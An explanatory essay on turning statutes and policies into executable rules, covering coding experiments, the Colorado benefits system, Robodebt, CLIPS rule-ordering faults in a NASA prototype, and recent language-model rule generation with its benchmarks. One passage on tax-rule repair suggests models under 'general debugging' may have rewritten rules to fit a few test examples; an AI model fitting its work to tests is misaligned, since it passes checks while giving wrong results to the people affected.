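Law looks like an easier domain because it has a written text, and courts have the authority to settle disputes about what that text means. People have therefore tried for decades to translate statutes into rules, and some now use language models to do it.

In a well-known early attempt, researchers at Imperial College London turned much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program, which they published in 1986. Under the Act, a child born in the United Kingdom after it took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country. This text already reads almost like a rule, and a programmer can write it as a single rule with conditions for the place of birth, the date and the parent's status. But "settled" needs further rules, and its definition depends on whether someone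 is "ordinarily resident". Deciding that can require judgement, and the program's user has to supply the answer.

Several people have to encode the same text independently to show how much the resulting rules depend on who wrote them. In an Australian experiment, three coders encoded parts of the country's Copyright Act. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a follow-up with two groups of four law students in Dhaka. Both experiments used a logic for obligations, permissions and exceptions. The coders first defined "atoms", which are basic statements such as "copyright subsists in the work", and then combined them into rules.

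The researchers measured what share of the atoms and rules two encodings had in common, first as the coders had written them and again after some reconciliation. In the earlier experiment, reconciliation mainly meant tidying names and wording, while the later team matched atoms and rules that differed in form but had the same meaning.

| Similarity between encodings | Three coders, alone | Three coders, after agreeing on key atoms | Two groups, alone | Two groups, with monitoring |
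|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms as written | 4% | 58% | 47% | 89% |
| Atoms after reconciliation | 40% | 85% | 58% | 98% |
| Rules as written | 0% | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| Rules after reconciliation | 17% | 39% | 38% | 97% |

Three experienced coders working alone produced no rules in common. Even after reconciliation, the students' independent rules matched less than two-fifths of the time. The high figures in the last column come from sessions that the research team monitored after training participants in its own method. These figures may partly reflect how closely both groups followed the same teachers. The monitored and independent sessions also covered different sections of the Act. With so few coders, other people might have produced different results in either experiment.

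Coders can read the law the same way and still write rules with low similarity. One coder may write "if A or B, then C", and another may write "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The two versions share no rule but give the same answer in every case. The blogger gauntlet173 made this objection to the Australian experiment in *ICAIL 2021*, arguing that it should have controlled for how participants interpreted the Act. Coders also choose different levels of detail. One might treat "car in a park" as a single concept, while another builds it from smaller ones.

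The experiments compared the text of two rule sets R, but correctness depends on M, the answers they prescribe. A solver could compare the answers by searching for a case that two encodings decide differently, as Cedar's analyser does for two sets of policies. The coders would first need to agree on a common set of atoms, so that the solver could test both encodings on the same case. Even identical answers would not show that the encodings are right, since both coders could have misread the source in the same way.

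Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, compared encodings with the law itself. They asked fifteen teams to turn a short passage of the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The passage lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and alimony, and certain student debts unless repaying the student debt would cause "undue hardship".

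Under settled law, courts consider each debt separately, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan needs advice on both. Only two of the fifteen tools advised on both. Several teams thought that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. Two members of one team discussed how odd this seemed but concluded that it was the correct reading of the text. Other tools stopped asking questions as soon as a user reported owing child support, so they never mentioned possible relief from student debt.

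Having a law student on the team did not clearly help. One of the six mixed teams got the structure right, compared with one of the nine others, though there were too few teams to rule out a benefit. In the recordings, several of the law students stated the law correctly in conversation, but then gave the programmer an outline or flowchart that did not say what should happen when a user had several kinds of debt. The programmer decided that instead. In the successful mixed team, the partners kept explaining the law and the code to each other until the law student could write instructions that were nearly a program.

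The term "undue hardship" caused a different problem because it has no precise meaning. Most US courts apply a strict test based on whether the debtor could maintain a minimal standard of living, whether the situation is likely to last, and whether the debtor has tried to repay. Other courts weigh all the circumstances. None of the teams without a law student noticed the ambiguity. Six simply asked users whether they faced undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out.

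All six mixed teams did notice. Five of them wanted conditions that a computer could apply, so they replaced the courts' tests with more precise and stricter ones, such as whether the debtor's income was below the federal poverty line. This made the rules clearer than the law but also wrong about some debtors, since courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line. The sixth team told users to consult a lawyer.

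Every team tested its tool, but none recognised the errors. Programmers led the testing even in the mixed teams, and in half of those teams the law student took no part. A test can expose a misreading only if someone who does not share the misreading supplies the expected answer. Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists but none of the six law students were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases.

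The participants were students who worked for a few hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against extending the results to companies with long schedules and large budgets. The closest parallels are volunteer projects and legal hackathons. Still, the task covered only a few lines of statute, and most of the errors concerned the part whose meaning is settled.

### Colorado and Robodebt

Professional programmers with months or years to work have made similar mistakes. The Colorado Benefits Management System went live in September 2004 to decide who qualified for medical assistance, food stamps and welfare. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that it made hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations. A private company, EDS, built the rule engine, while programmers employed by the state wrote the rules as decision tables.

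Citron traces many of the errors to the tables, where the programmers had translated hundreds of rules incorrectly, partly because they lacked knowledge of benefits policy. Some of what they wrote had no source in the law. Escher and colleagues mention that the system asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appears in no legal text or administrative guidance for the programme. An engine without faults would still have asked this question, because it was in the rules.

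The share of food stamp decisions with errors rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 per cent. In 2008 Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million over errors in processing food assistance. The rules may not have caused all of these errors. County workers entered the facts of each case, and GCPI (2026), a poverty research centre at Georgetown University, reports that one moderately complex application could involve 80 screens and manual copying between them. Citron adds that, even after years of repairs, people affected by a decision could not readily tell whether a wrong rule or a wrong fact had caused it.

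The errors in the tables were mostly accidents. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) also attributes wrong rules in benefits systems generally to mistake or inattention more often than to intent. Citron points out that such accidents still change policy. An agency normally has to invite public comment before changing a rule, but a programmer who mistranslates one changes it for everybody without telling anyone, and often without knowing.

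Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong at an earlier stage. It demanded money from people who had received welfare, on the grounds that they had earned more than they had declared. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year, although entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job, claimed benefits and truthfully declared no income. Averaging assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The 13 fortnights without work then seem to contain $13,000 of undeclared earnings, so the scheme calculates a debt that the person does not owe.

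A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that this use of averaging had no proper legal basis. Escher and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute the haphazard design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and reduce spending. They also note that the developers could have adopted standards proposed by lawyers and officials.

Both systems failed the rules condition, since M differed from D however well the engines worked, but the two failures call for different checks. In Colorado, the tables departed from the policy the state was supposed to apply, so a line-by-line comparison with that policy could have found the errors. In Robodebt, averaging was the policy, so the software would have matched the department's instructions. Only comparing those instructions with social security law would have revealed the fault.

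## When engine and rules each pass but the combination fails

In Colorado and in Robodebt, the fault lay in the rules or in the policy behind them. A system can also give wrong answers when the engine works as its manual describes and the rules are right as their author understood them. This happens when the author understands the rules to mean something different from what they mean under the manual's definitions.

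### One rule set with two meanings

Under the benefits office's original two rules, an applicant with an income of 800 and savings of 20,000 matches both the grant and the refusal. A first-match engine would grant the benefit because the grant rule comes first in the list, but one that lets refusals override grants would refuse it.

Suppose the law excludes this applicant. The author wrote the rules for an engine in which refusals override, but the office bought a first-match engine. Let M₁ be the first-match reading of the rules and M₂ the author's reading. The engine's developers can prove that E = M₁ for every rule set and every case, and a lawyer using the author's reading can confirm that M₂ = D for every applicant. Both are correct, but the office still pays this applicant, who is not entitled to the money.

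The argument for the two conditions, E = M = D, works only if M is the same in both equations. Here, more testing of the engine against M₁ or more review of the rules under M₂ would find no errors. Someone has to ask both the developers and the author what happens when two rules match.

O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that if a developer does not fully understand how an engine chooses between matching rules, the knowledge base can pass its checks and the system can still behave unexpectedly. Their example is OPS5, a rule language that offers several methods of choosing.

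### Right answers from faulty parts

With a single M, the two conditions together guarantee right answers. But a system can also give right answers when neither condition holds. Suppose the law grants the benefit on an income of at most 1,000, but rule 1 has "below 1,000" by mistake. Suppose the engine also has the fault described at the start and treats "below" as "at most". An applicant with an income of exactly 1,000 should get the benefit and does, because the two errors cancel.

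An engine fault can also be irrelevant to a particular office. The engine condition covers every rule set in the language, so an engine that miscalculates dates fails it, but this fault doesn't affect an office whose rules don't involve dates. That office only needs E(R, x) = M(R, x) for its own rule set R and each case x in its scope.

Because errors can cancel, even this narrower condition is not strictly necessary. However, if the system is right about a case, the two conditions either both hold or both fail for that case, because E = D and so M equals E exactly when it equals D. Once someone has shown that the engine follows the rules in a case, the answer can be right only if the rules are right too.

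A designer should still want both conditions, because the errors may stop cancelling out. If the supplier corrects how the engine handles "below", applicants on exactly 1,000 will lose the benefit even though nobody has changed the rules. If the office adds another rule that uses "below" correctly, the engine will misapply it. If the system explains its decisions by printing the rule it used, a successful applicant on exactly 1,000 will see a rule that excludes them.

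### Adding up partial assurance

Tests usually show only that each condition holds in most cases. Suppose that, in 10,000 cases, the engine departs from the rules in 100 and the rules depart from the law in 100. Each condition then holds in 99 per cent of cases, but the failures may fall in 200 different cases, so the system is guaranteed to be right in only 9,800, or 98 per cent. In general, if the conditions fail at rates a and b, the proportion of cases the system gets right is at least 1 − a − b.

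The true figure may be higher. If both conditions fail in the same 100 cases, the system is right in at least 99 per cent of cases. If the only possible answers are grant and refuse, it is right in every case, because the second error reverses the first. A drug dose can be wrong in many ways, so two errors about a dose would rarely cancel.

The calculation also requires both percentages to describe the same population of cases. Testers often check an engine on generated inputs and the rules on real files. An engine that is right for 99 per cent of random incomes may be wrong for every income of exactly 1,000, and many real applicants may earn exactly that if they limit their hours to stay eligible. The office could then decide far fewer than 98 per cent of cases correctly.

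### How execution affects meaning

Conflict resolution, the choice between matching rules, is one of several features that make a rule's effect depend on how the engine runs. CLIPS, a rule language developed at NASA, has most of these features. Rushby and Crow (1990) describe its engine in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*. The engine keeps the current facts in a working memory. It repeatedly finds the rules whose conditions match those facts, picks one and carries out its actions, until no rule matches or a rule halts it.

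CLIPS uses three criteria to choose which rule to fire. A rule that has just fired does not fire again until the facts behind it change. Rules that become applicable when new facts are added generally fire before rules that have been waiting. An author can also give a rule a numerical priority, called its salience, and rules with higher salience generally fire first. Rules can still tie, and the CLIPS documentation does not specify which tied rule fires first.

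A CLIPS rule can also retract facts. In basic Datalog, rules only add facts, so a rule that matches now will still match later, whatever fires in between, and the engine reaches the same conclusions in any order. Retraction removes this guarantee because one rule can delete a fact that another rule needs. Rushby and Crow give an abstract example with four rules, which might describe the handling of applications in a benefits office:

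- A new application goes to the north team and stops being new.
- A new application goes to the south team and stops being new.
- An application with the north team moves on to payment.
- An application with the south team moves on to payment, unless it has a flag.

An ordinary application reaches payment whichever team gets it. A flagged application reaches payment through the north team but gets stuck with the south team, so its outcome depends on which of the first two rules fires. This rule set is therefore not confluent, since confluence requires that such choices never affect the final result.

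Term rewriting, the study of systems that repeatedly replace one expression with another, has a standard test for confluence. For systems that always stop, the test checks whether each pair of rules that can apply to the same expression gives results that can later be rewritten to a common expression. In the example, the only such pair is the first two rules, and both lead to payment, so the test finds nothing wrong. It misses the flagged application because neither rule mentions a flag. Rushby and Crow found that the test also fails when a high-priority rule, rather than an "unless", handles the exception. These examples counted against their earlier conjecture that such tests could be adapted to rule languages.

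"Unless" relies on the closed-world assumption, under which a CLIPS program treats any fact not currently in working memory as false. For example, one rule might refuse applicants with savings above 16,000 unless they are recorded as carers, while another records anyone who receives a carer's allowance as a carer. If the refusal rule fires first, the office turns away a carer whom the second rule would have recorded. Stratified negation prevents this by determining who is a carer before applying the refusal rule. Without it, the rule author has to control the order, for example by setting priorities.

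Retraction can also keep an engine running forever if one rule adds a fact, another removes it, and the removal lets the first rule fire again. One way to prove that a rule set stops is to find a quantity that every firing reduces and that cannot fall forever, such as the number of unprocessed applications.

A duplicate rule can be harmless or harmful depending on the engine, as ONCOCIN's builders noted. In a first-match engine, a copy placed below the original has no effect, because every case that matches it has already stopped at the original. A copy placed higher up may fire before a conflicting rule and change the answer. In an engine that adds up evidence, suppose a rule gives a claim 30 points for irregular income, and the system sends any claim with 50 points or more to a fraud investigator. If the rule appears twice, the claim gets 60 points and goes to the investigator because of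 a single piece of evidence. O'Keefe and O'Leary say that redundancy reduces efficiency but does not necessarily cause logical problems, which is true of the first engine but not the second.

Checks for anomalies therefore rest on assumptions about the engine. KB-Reducer, the Bell Laboratories checker, gives fully meaningful results only for an engine that never retracts a conclusion, uses no conflict resolution and has all the available data before it starts. Preece writes that anomaly detection does not work very well for languages like OPS5, which people often use to program step-by-step procedures, because a purely logical reading of the rules is too approximate. Checkers can also have order problems. KB-Reducer's first method for finding redundant rules was incorrect because its results depended on the order in which it processed the rules.

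### The Manned Maneuvering Unit

The Manned Maneuvering Unit was a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside a spacecraft. It had two redundant sides, A and B, each with electronics that turned the pilot's commands into thruster firings. When something failed, the pilot had to diagnose it by hand. Developers wrote a prototype in CLIPS to automate the diagnosis, using a simplified model of the unit. They gave the code to Rushby and Crow to evaluate. The prototype was only a demonstration and had not been exhaustively tested.

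The program had 104 rules, 73 of which encoded the correct thruster settings for the various commands. It compared these settings with the signals that the electronics sent. If a side failed in normal operation, the program tested each side alone in backup mode, starting with the suspected side. If only one side passed, the program selected it. If both passed, it selected the one that had not failed originally, and if neither passed, it requested help.

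Rushby and Crow tried to prove that the program carried out these steps in the right sequence. Describing exactly how CLIPS chooses rules seemed to require modeling the core of the engine, so they used an approximate semantics that leaves the choice open. Anything proved this way holds whichever matching rule the engine picks.

The method suits properties that no single step can break. For example, to prove that no applicant ever has both a grant and a refusal on file, it is enough to show that nobody starts with both and that no rule adds one when the other is there. The benefits office could ensure this by adding "if there is no decision yet" to both of its rules. But the applicant with an income of 800 and savings of 20,000 would then get whichever decision came first, so the proof would not show that the decision was right.

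The attempt to verify the backpack program failed. Rushby and Crow studied the rules exhaustively but could not reconcile them with the program's behaviour, so they ran experiments. They found that once side A is under suspicion and running in backup mode, a rule that declares A good matches at the same time as any rule that detects a fault in it. The program has no separate record of a passed test. It treats A as good if no fault-detecting rule fires, so any fault-detecting rule that matches has to fire before the rule that declares A good.

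They did go first, but only because they came earlier in the file. This implementation of CLIPS happened to prefer earlier rules when nothing else separated them. Rushby and Crow moved the recovery rules ahead of the tests and ran a case in which side A was faulty in both modes:

| Order of rules in the file | What fires once A is in backup mode | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|
| Tests first, as in the original | A rule that detects the fault | bad |
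| Recovery rules first | The rule that declares A good | good, without a test |

The CLIPS documentation warned users not to rely on the order of tied rules, but the developers had apparently come to believe that earlier rules always went first. Rushby and Crow call this mistake "not unreasonable", since running the program never contradicted it.

To identify which condition failed, we have to redefine M(R, x) as the set of all answers that the documentation permits. The engine condition then requires E(R, x) to belong to this set, and the rules condition requires every answer in the set to be right. Together, the two conditions still guarantee a right answer. In this example, CLIPS met the engine condition because the documentation permits both firing orders, but the rules failed theirs because one of those orders skips the test.

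No amount of testing with the original file on that version of CLIPS would have revealed this fault. Rushby and Crow ran thousands of generated cases, and the program correctly handled those in which the suspect side failed its backup test. The tests did find other faults. They divided the inputs into eleven classes, and the program misbehaved on four:

- With no command from the pilot, it went into an infinite loop, so it would not notice a thruster that was firing by itself.
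- With several commands at once, no rule applied, and the program reported normal operation without testing anything.
- In the other two classes, it announced a "coupled" failure before it had checked the second side, although it then recovered properly.

Reading the rules and running a checking tool exposed simpler mistakes, including two rules with the same name, misspelt facts, and four rules that required the automatic attitude control to be off when it should have been on.

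As an experiment, Rushby and Crow rewrote the program in BASIC, a simple conventional language. The BASIC version took about 100 lines, while the corresponding CLIPS rules took 1,467. The task partly explains the difference, because the program follows a fixed procedure and needs little of the expert judgement that rule languages were designed for.

They recommended that NASA re-examine any rule-based program intended for critical use and ask whether it needed a rule language. If CLIPS was essential, they wanted strict development standards and better checking tools. They also proposed a test mode in which CLIPS would put tied rules in random order, which would probably have exposed the fault quickly. If the rule that detects the fault and the rule that declares A good are equally likely to go first, the chance that ten runs with a faulty side A all miss the problem is about one in a thousand.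 A fault that appears only when several ties fall a particular way would take many more runs to find.

The authors could also have fixed the order with priorities, as the documentation advised. But the program already used eight levels of priority, enough to trigger a warning from the CLIPS checking tool.

Rushby and Crow call it "a dangerous delusion" to think that people can understand rule-based programs without knowing how the engine runs them. Their evidence is one prototype, which they admit was badly suited to CLIPS and may be an extreme example. It is good evidence about CLIPS and similar languages, but it does not apply to Datalog, whose semantics is defined without reference to firing order.

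### Testing how the parts work together

O'Leary (1988), in *Methods of Validating Expert Systems*, objects that testing the knowledge base and the engine separately misses how they work together. A tester can instead treat the whole system as a black box and judge its decisions, or examine why it made them.

M defines how the engine should apply the rules, so checks based on the same M also cover the combination. The objection therefore does not refute the argument for the two conditions, but it is a fair criticism of the many projects that never wrote M down. Judging the whole system's decisions is not enough by itself either. The backpack program gave the right answers for faulty suspect sides until somebody changed the order of the file.

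Waldinger and Stickel (1992), in *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems*, use a single logical theory to describe the rules, how the rule language works and the subject the rules deal with. They check a property, such as that the system always stops or can never reach a certain state, by stating it as a conjecture and proving it. In their 1991 conference paper, *Proving properties of rule-based systems*, they say that the method also covers systems that delete facts, and that it can generate test cases.

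If a single theory covers both the rules and the engine, both must be checked under the same convention. In the benefits office, the theory would have to state whether the first match wins or a refusal overrides. Under the first-match convention, an attempt to prove that nobody with savings of 20,000 gets the benefit would fail. The theory still has to describe the real engine correctly. If it stated that refusals override but the office ran a first-match engine, the proof would succeed and the applicant would still be paid.

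Such proofs took a lot of work. Gamble, Roman and colleagues also worked on them in *Applying Formal Verification Methods to Pure Rule-Based Programs*. In a review a few years later, Preece reports that most such attempts had covered only toy problems, such as noughts and crosses or bagging groceries. The exception was a project at IBM, which adapted its own method for developing reliable software to an industrial-size system. Preece adds that people had serious difficulty obtaining formal specifications to prove the systems against.

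In *Validating dynamic properties of rule-based systems*, Preece, Grossner and Radhakrishnan (1996) examined the paths a program takes to its answers. They studied a CLIPS program that solves a puzzle called Blackbox, in which the player fires beams into a closed grid and uses the points where they emerge to work out which squares contain balls. One of their tools analysed a simplified form of the program, with 512 rules, and found 516 paths, each a set of linked rules that together reach a goal, such as placing a ball on the grid. Another tool read the log of each run to see which paths the program had followed.

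The program attempted ten random puzzles five times each, with different amounts of data. When data were scarcest, the number of rules that fired fell by 60 per cent and the number of goals reached fell by 39 per cent by the most generous count. The average score was 291, where 300 is the worst possible, so the program solved hardly any of the puzzles even though it still reached most of its goals.

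The logs helped explain why. Two paths began with the same rule, but one ended by placing a ball and marking squares as empty, and the other by reporting a conflict. When certain data were missing, the shared rule still fired, but the first path could not finish, so the program reported a conflict and failed to record squares whose contents it had worked out. Preece and colleagues concluded that the shared rule should fire only when the program could record its findings. They say that checking the rules alone could not have revealed the problems they found, and the program had already been through the CLIPS checking tool.

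This kind of testing depends on the logs containing enough information. In the backpack program, a side passes its backup test when no fault-detecting rule fires, so a pass leaves the same trace as a skipped test. A tester could not tell them apart without knowing whether the side was faulty. The program would have to record each test it runs.

**Languages where rule order doesn't matter.** Datalog and Cedar avoid much of the problem by design, because neither Datalog's least model nor the decisions of Cedar's Lean model depend on the order of the rules. An author may still misunderstand the language, for example by expecting an earlier permit to override a later forbid. But the mistake gives the same wrong answer on every correct engine and in any rule order, so testers can find and reproduce it.

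Rule authors can get some of the same protection in other languages by writing rules that never conflict. The benefits office's rewritten rules build the savings limit into the grant rule, so the applicant with savings of 20,000 matches only the refusal, and a first-match engine gives the same answer as one in which refusals override grants. Rushby and Crow point out that rule authors may be able to replace priorities by adding an "unless" to the more general rule. This is safe when the exception depends on an input fact such as savings. If the engine has yet to derive the exception, as with the carers, the order matters again.

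Order-independent rules suit decisions such as whether to grant a benefit or allow a request. They are awkward for procedures like the astronaut's, in which the program has to switch off one side before it tests the other. For such procedures, Rushby and Crow suggest recording the current step as an explicit fact, so that a rule could move the program from state 3 to state 7 if side B passes its test. They thought that proving the sequence would have been relatively straightforward if the backpack program had worked this way.

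## Rules written by language models

The programmers of the backpack program misunderstood how CLIPS chose between tied rules. In many systems from 2025 and 2026, a language model writes the rules instead of a programmer, working from a statute, a company policy or a set of instructions. A deterministic engine, which always gives the same answer to the same input, then applies the rules to each case.

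Researchers have used language models to turn several kinds of text into rules. The system in *ATA* (2025) formalises a company's terms and conditions once, and experts can correct the result. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) uses a model to help translate US tax law into Prolog, a logic-programming language, so that an engine can look for inconsistencies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns an AI agent's written instructions into Cedar policies that restrict what the agent can do.

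Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, argue against having a language model decide each case itself instead of writing rules, partly because models change without notice. In March 2026 they tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 68 cases under an invented law on spacecraft crews, and it decided 61 correctly. In April the model of the same name decided 67 correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. Stored rules would have given the same answers in both months. All three have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they are affiliated with Aethis, which develops the eligibility system they evaluate. Aethis is piloting the system in UK immigration cases, where solicitors make the decisions.

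If the model misreads a clause while writing the rules, the engine will repeat the error for every applicant until somebody notices.

### Finding the text, formalising it and running the rules

Simpson and colleagues divide the process into three levels:

- Level 1 is finding and parsing the source text. If the system misses a section of the law, its rules will lack whatever that section says.
- Level 2 is formalisation, in which the model turns the text into rules.
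- Level 3 is execution, in which the engine applies the rules.

They guarantee only execution, which corresponds to the engine condition. The rules condition covers the other two levels and also errors in the source text itself, such as those in the instructions behind Robodebt.

Formalisation needs its own check because a proof about the engine starts from the finished rules, and an anomaly checker compares the rules only with each other. The spacecraft law shows what both can miss. It requires a pilot to have 500 flight hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over (B) are exempt, except on orbital missions (C), and anyone with 1,000 flight hours (D) is always exempt. The correct rule is:

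```
A or (B and not C) or D
```

A model might instead take the last exemption as merely restoring the one for age:

```
A or (B and (not C or D))
```

A 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence passes under the correct rule and fails under the other. Yet both formulas are well formed, free of contradiction and able to decide every case. The mistake is realistic, since most of the models Simpson and colleagues tested treated the 1,000-hour exemption as dependent on age when they decided cases directly.

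Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, measured both the internal consistency of translated requirements and their fidelity to the text. Their system translates engineering requirements into a logic for statements about the order of events. A solver confirmed that 86 per cent of the translations were satisfiable, meaning that some sequence of events could make them true, but only 28 per cent were equivalent to the reference translation. At least 58 per cent were therefore satisfiable but differed in meaning from the reference, although some of these may have been acceptable readings of an ambiguous requirement.

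A clean report from a rule checker is weak evidence that the rules are correct. In *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz, 2026), a language model wrote safety rules for a small process plant from 15 rows of structured data. All the rules had valid syntax, and the checks found no conflicts or redundancies. A rule that closed the wrong valve could pass the same checks, so the method also has experts review the rules.

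### A perfect score on 225 scenarios

The Aethis engine gave the expected answer in all 225 scenarios of its developers' main benchmark. The scenarios cover four subjects:

| Subject | Scenarios | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of life in the UK, for citizenship | 56 | British law and official guidance |
| English language, for citizenship | 43 | Official guidance |
| Spacecraft crews | 68 | An invented statute |
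| Construction insurance | 58 | An invented policy modelled on real clauses |

For this test, Simpson and colleagues ran the engine on what they call gold-standard fixtures, which are reference rules in formal form, and measured its accuracy as agreement with those same fixtures. The score therefore compares E with M and gives little evidence about whether M equals D, the right answer in law.

The first subject in the table shows the problem. Applicants meet the requirement if they have passed the test, are under 18 or at least 65, have a medical exemption, or are excused at an official's discretion. A Python program calculated the 56 expected answers from this formula. If its author had misread the upper age limit as 60, the program would have listed a 64-year-old as exempt, an engine with the same formula would have given the same answer, and the score would still have been 56 out of 56.

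The evidence that the rules are correct is stronger for citizenship than for insurance. Doake, an immigration solicitor with more than twenty years' experience, wrote the citizenship scenarios and validated the formal rules, and the team checked the English-language answers by hand against official guidance. Simpson, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance scenarios, and no insurance professional has validated them.

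The benchmark also does not test whether language models can write the rules, the step that distinguishes this design from older ones. Simpson and colleagues did not use them to write the reference rules, so even a perfect match with the law would not show that a model can formalise the law.

### 949 cases from LegalBench

Simpson and colleagues' other experiment tests the rules condition more directly, because other people supplied the cases and the right answers. It used nine tasks, with 949 cases, from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. For each task, their system generated a rule set from LegalBench's unaltered description of the task. They tested the rules on cases they had written from the law, typically four to eight per task, and not on LegalBench's cases. For some tasks, they added guidance based on legal practice.

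A language model, Sonnet 4.6, read each case and extracted the facts, and the engine applied the rules to them. For comparison, three models answered the same questions without an engine:

| | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six random tasks (850 cases) | All 949 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated rules and engine | 96 (97.0%) | 804 (94.6%) | 900 (94.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 88 (88.9%) | 791 (93.1%) | 879 (92.6%) |
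| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 75 (75.8%) | 796 (93.6%) | 871 (91.8%) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89 (89.9%) | 506 (59.5%) | 595 (62.7%) |

GPT-5.4's low total comes largely from the format of the prompt. On one of the random tasks, a simpler prompt raised its score from 83 to 143 out of 154.

The team chose three tasks because their rules combine several conditions, such as the test for whether evidence is hearsay. These tasks are the best evidence about formalisation, and the rules did well on them. But the developers had access to all 99 cases while adjusting the system's hints, so the cases were not an independent test. For the random tasks, they used half of the cases to adjust the hints and the other half for the final test. Most of those tasks only require deciding whether a clause or message belongs to a category, so the rule has a single condition and the engine's output mostly repeats the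 judgement of the model that extracted the facts. On the random tasks, the system's lead over Opus and Sonnet was too small to be statistically significant.

A score of 94.8 per cent also combines several sources of error. Any of the 49 wrong answers could come from a badly extracted fact or a badly written rule.

### Tests with answers from outside

Aethis relies mainly on test cases from subject experts. Each case gives an applicant's details and the correct outcome, and together the cases cover ordinary situations, edge cases and exceptions. A rule set must pass them all before deployment. When a test fails, the system reports which constraint produced the wrong answer, and the model tries again. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the tests cover only situations the experts thought of, and that nobody has independently reviewed the generated rules against authoritative interpretations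 of the law.

The correct answers needed to check rules can be hard to obtain. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this as a main obstacle to validating tax software, since the correct return depends on the individual taxpayer.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, use one existing collection of tax returns to correct rules written by a language model and another to test them. Their system has the model write a separate function for each calculated cell of the US tax forms, which produces more than 10,000 lines of Lean. It runs the functions on returns from a free tax program, compares every cell with the expected value, and has the model rewrite any function that gets a cell wrong. After the repairs are finished, they test the system once on 51 returns that accountants wrote for a separate benchmark.

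These are the shares of returns with every cell correct for the 2024 tax year. General debugging means that the model revised the program as it saw fit after seeing test results:

| Model | Single translation | General debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 100% | 86.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.4% | 72.5% | 35.3% |

The rules GPT-6 wrote needed no repairs. When it filled in 2025 returns directly, without writing a program, it got at most 66 per cent right, even with web search, so most of its improvement came from writing rules. GPT-5.5 did badly in 2024 mainly because it got the refund cell wrong, which made every return with a refund incorrect. Cell-by-cell repair helped it far more in 2025, raising its score from 17.5 to 95 per cent.

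GPT-6 and Opus produced worse programs with general debugging than with a single translation. The drop may partly reflect variation between runs, but it would also be expected if the models rewrote rules to fit a few examples and made them wrong for other taxpayers. The tax returns used for repair included at most two examples per form.

For 2024, the accountants' returns exercised 98.6 per cent of the cells but only 73.1 per cent of the branches, which are alternative paths through a calculation, such as one for married people who file separately. The rules could therefore get a perfect score despite errors in the other 26.9 per cent of the branches.

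Tax forms are also easier to formalise than statutes, because the tax authority has already done much of the interpretation and written the result as numbered steps for ordinary taxpayers. Small models still fail at the task. Qwen 3.6 8B got no returns right by any method, and *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) found that smaller models solved only a handful of cases when they had to translate both the statute and the facts without examples.

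### Comparing independent translations

Han and colleagues also checked whether Opus 5.5's functions for 50 randomly chosen cells agreed with reference versions on every possible input. An AI coding tool proved 43 pairs equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Opus was wrong in six of these and the reference in one, so a disagreement can come from an error on either side, as with Cedar's two engines. The faulty reference gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the instructions specify $200,000.

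Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks is a commercial service that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. A language model first turns the policy into rules for an SMT solver. When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the question and answer into logic, using the vocabulary of those rules. The solver compares the three translations and then checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

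The team tested this on 563 questions and answers, three times each, with rules that nobody had reviewed:

| Translations that must agree | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one translation made | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 98.4% |
| Two of three | 191 (16.9%) | 14 | 99.2% |
| All three | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 99.4% |

An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. When all three translations had to agree, the service approved 179 answers, of which 10, or about one in 18, were wrong. With a single translation, about one in 13 approved answers was wrong. Requiring agreement reduced errors, but the service also approved about half as many correct answers. An and colleagues accept this because a company can send unapproved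 answers to a person or have the chatbot revise them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", but the system approved only 15 per cent of correct answers in this evaluation.

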